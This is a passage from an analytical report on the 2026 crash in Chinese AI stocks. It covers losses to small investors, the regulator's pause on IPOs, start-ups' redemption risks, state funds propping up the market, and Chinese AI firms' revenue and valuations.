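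The crash has so far done little visible harm to leading AI companies' research. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, after technology shares had been falling for months, and DeepSeek completed its second and much larger funding round in November. In CNA's *Has China's AI bubble burst?* (2026), analysts said the downturn did not necessarily threaten China's broader AI ambitions. This evidence covers only companies that had money or famous names before the crash, and leaves out promising start-ups without rich backers.

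### Who bears the losses?

Small investors lost heavily in the crash. A small-business owner from Hainan, who was losing money along with his friends, told Reuters that he had bought shares because state-backed funds owned stakes in companies such as Unitree, which he took as official support. By late October AI stocks made up 42 percent of the value of Chinese shares on the mainland and in Hong Kong, and 57 percent of trading, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported by AsiaOne.

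State-backed investors had been selling during the rallies to hold prices down and protect the market, but some of them sold at high prices to people who then lost money. The government will find it harder to get savers to finance AI if they conclude that its support does not protect them.

The weak market also threatens founders. In early November the CSRC told banks to pause IPOs and suspended large share sales by existing shareholders until markets recovered, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Reuters' *China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs, FT reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately confirm the report, but Yicai's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* (2026) found that the mainland exchanges had accepted only six applications since July, compared with 242 in the first half of the year.

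Companies with offshore parents have even fewer options. The CSRC has told some law firms that it will not approve these companies' listings outside the mainland, according to people cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026).

These delays are dangerous because of the redemption clauses. The state encouraged start-ups to raise money on the promise of a listing, and its regulator then slowed listings to support share prices. If the slowdown continues, more companies will miss their deadlines, and investors will have six months to demand their money back. Some will surely agree to wait, since a bankrupt company cannot repay them, but the founders will negotiate from a weak position.

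The state is also taking on more of the risk. On November 27 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for state-backed funds to do more to steady the market, according to Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026). The index of all STAR Market companies rose 14.2 percent that day. The statement was the cabinet's second of this kind in a month (Liu, *China's State Council meeting calls for greater role by 'national team'*, 2026). If state funds buy overpriced shares from private owners, the public bears any later loss.

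Whether building an AI industry justifies this is partly a question of fairness. Wang's account may be right about the country as a whole, but the founder on a debtor blacklist and the saver in Hainan bear much more than their share of the burden.

### Will customers pay?

In 2025 there was good reason to doubt the boom. Boullenois and colleagues cite a ranking of the world's 100 largest AI applications by annual recurring revenue, in which four Chinese companies earned $447 million, or 1.23 percent of the total. This figure probably leaves out much of the Chinese industry. The study also describes a ranking of 100 products with 23 Chinese developers, 19 of which earned most of their revenue abroad. If the two rankings are the same, the four companies are those that earned most of their revenue in China, and the low figure would reflect the weak home market rather than what Chinese companies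 can earn worldwide.

Boullenois and colleagues attribute that weakness to China's small service sector, the part of the economy where AI has earned money fastest, and to the reluctance of Chinese consumers and businesses to pay for software. Government buyers cannot easily make up for this. State bodies and state-owned companies issued tenders for large-model projects worth more than 1.3 billion yuan (about $180 million) in the first half of 2024. That was more than double the total for all of 2023, but far less than the 307.7 billion yuan investors put into AI companies in the first half of 2026.

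Revenue improved in 2026. Z.AI alone had annual recurring revenue of $1 billion in July, more than twice the $447 million of those four companies. Its revenue from online services in the first half of the year was more than 27 times as high as a year earlier, according to Yicai Global. In September it raised its end-2026 target for annual recurring revenue by a quarter, to $3 billion.

The target is ambitious, because Z.AI would have to triple its July figure in five months. If it succeeds, its value on November 24 would be about seven times its annual recurring revenue. At the late June share price, when enthusiasm peaked, its value would have been more than 50 times that revenue. Investors who bought then could therefore have lost most of their money even if they were right that customers would come.
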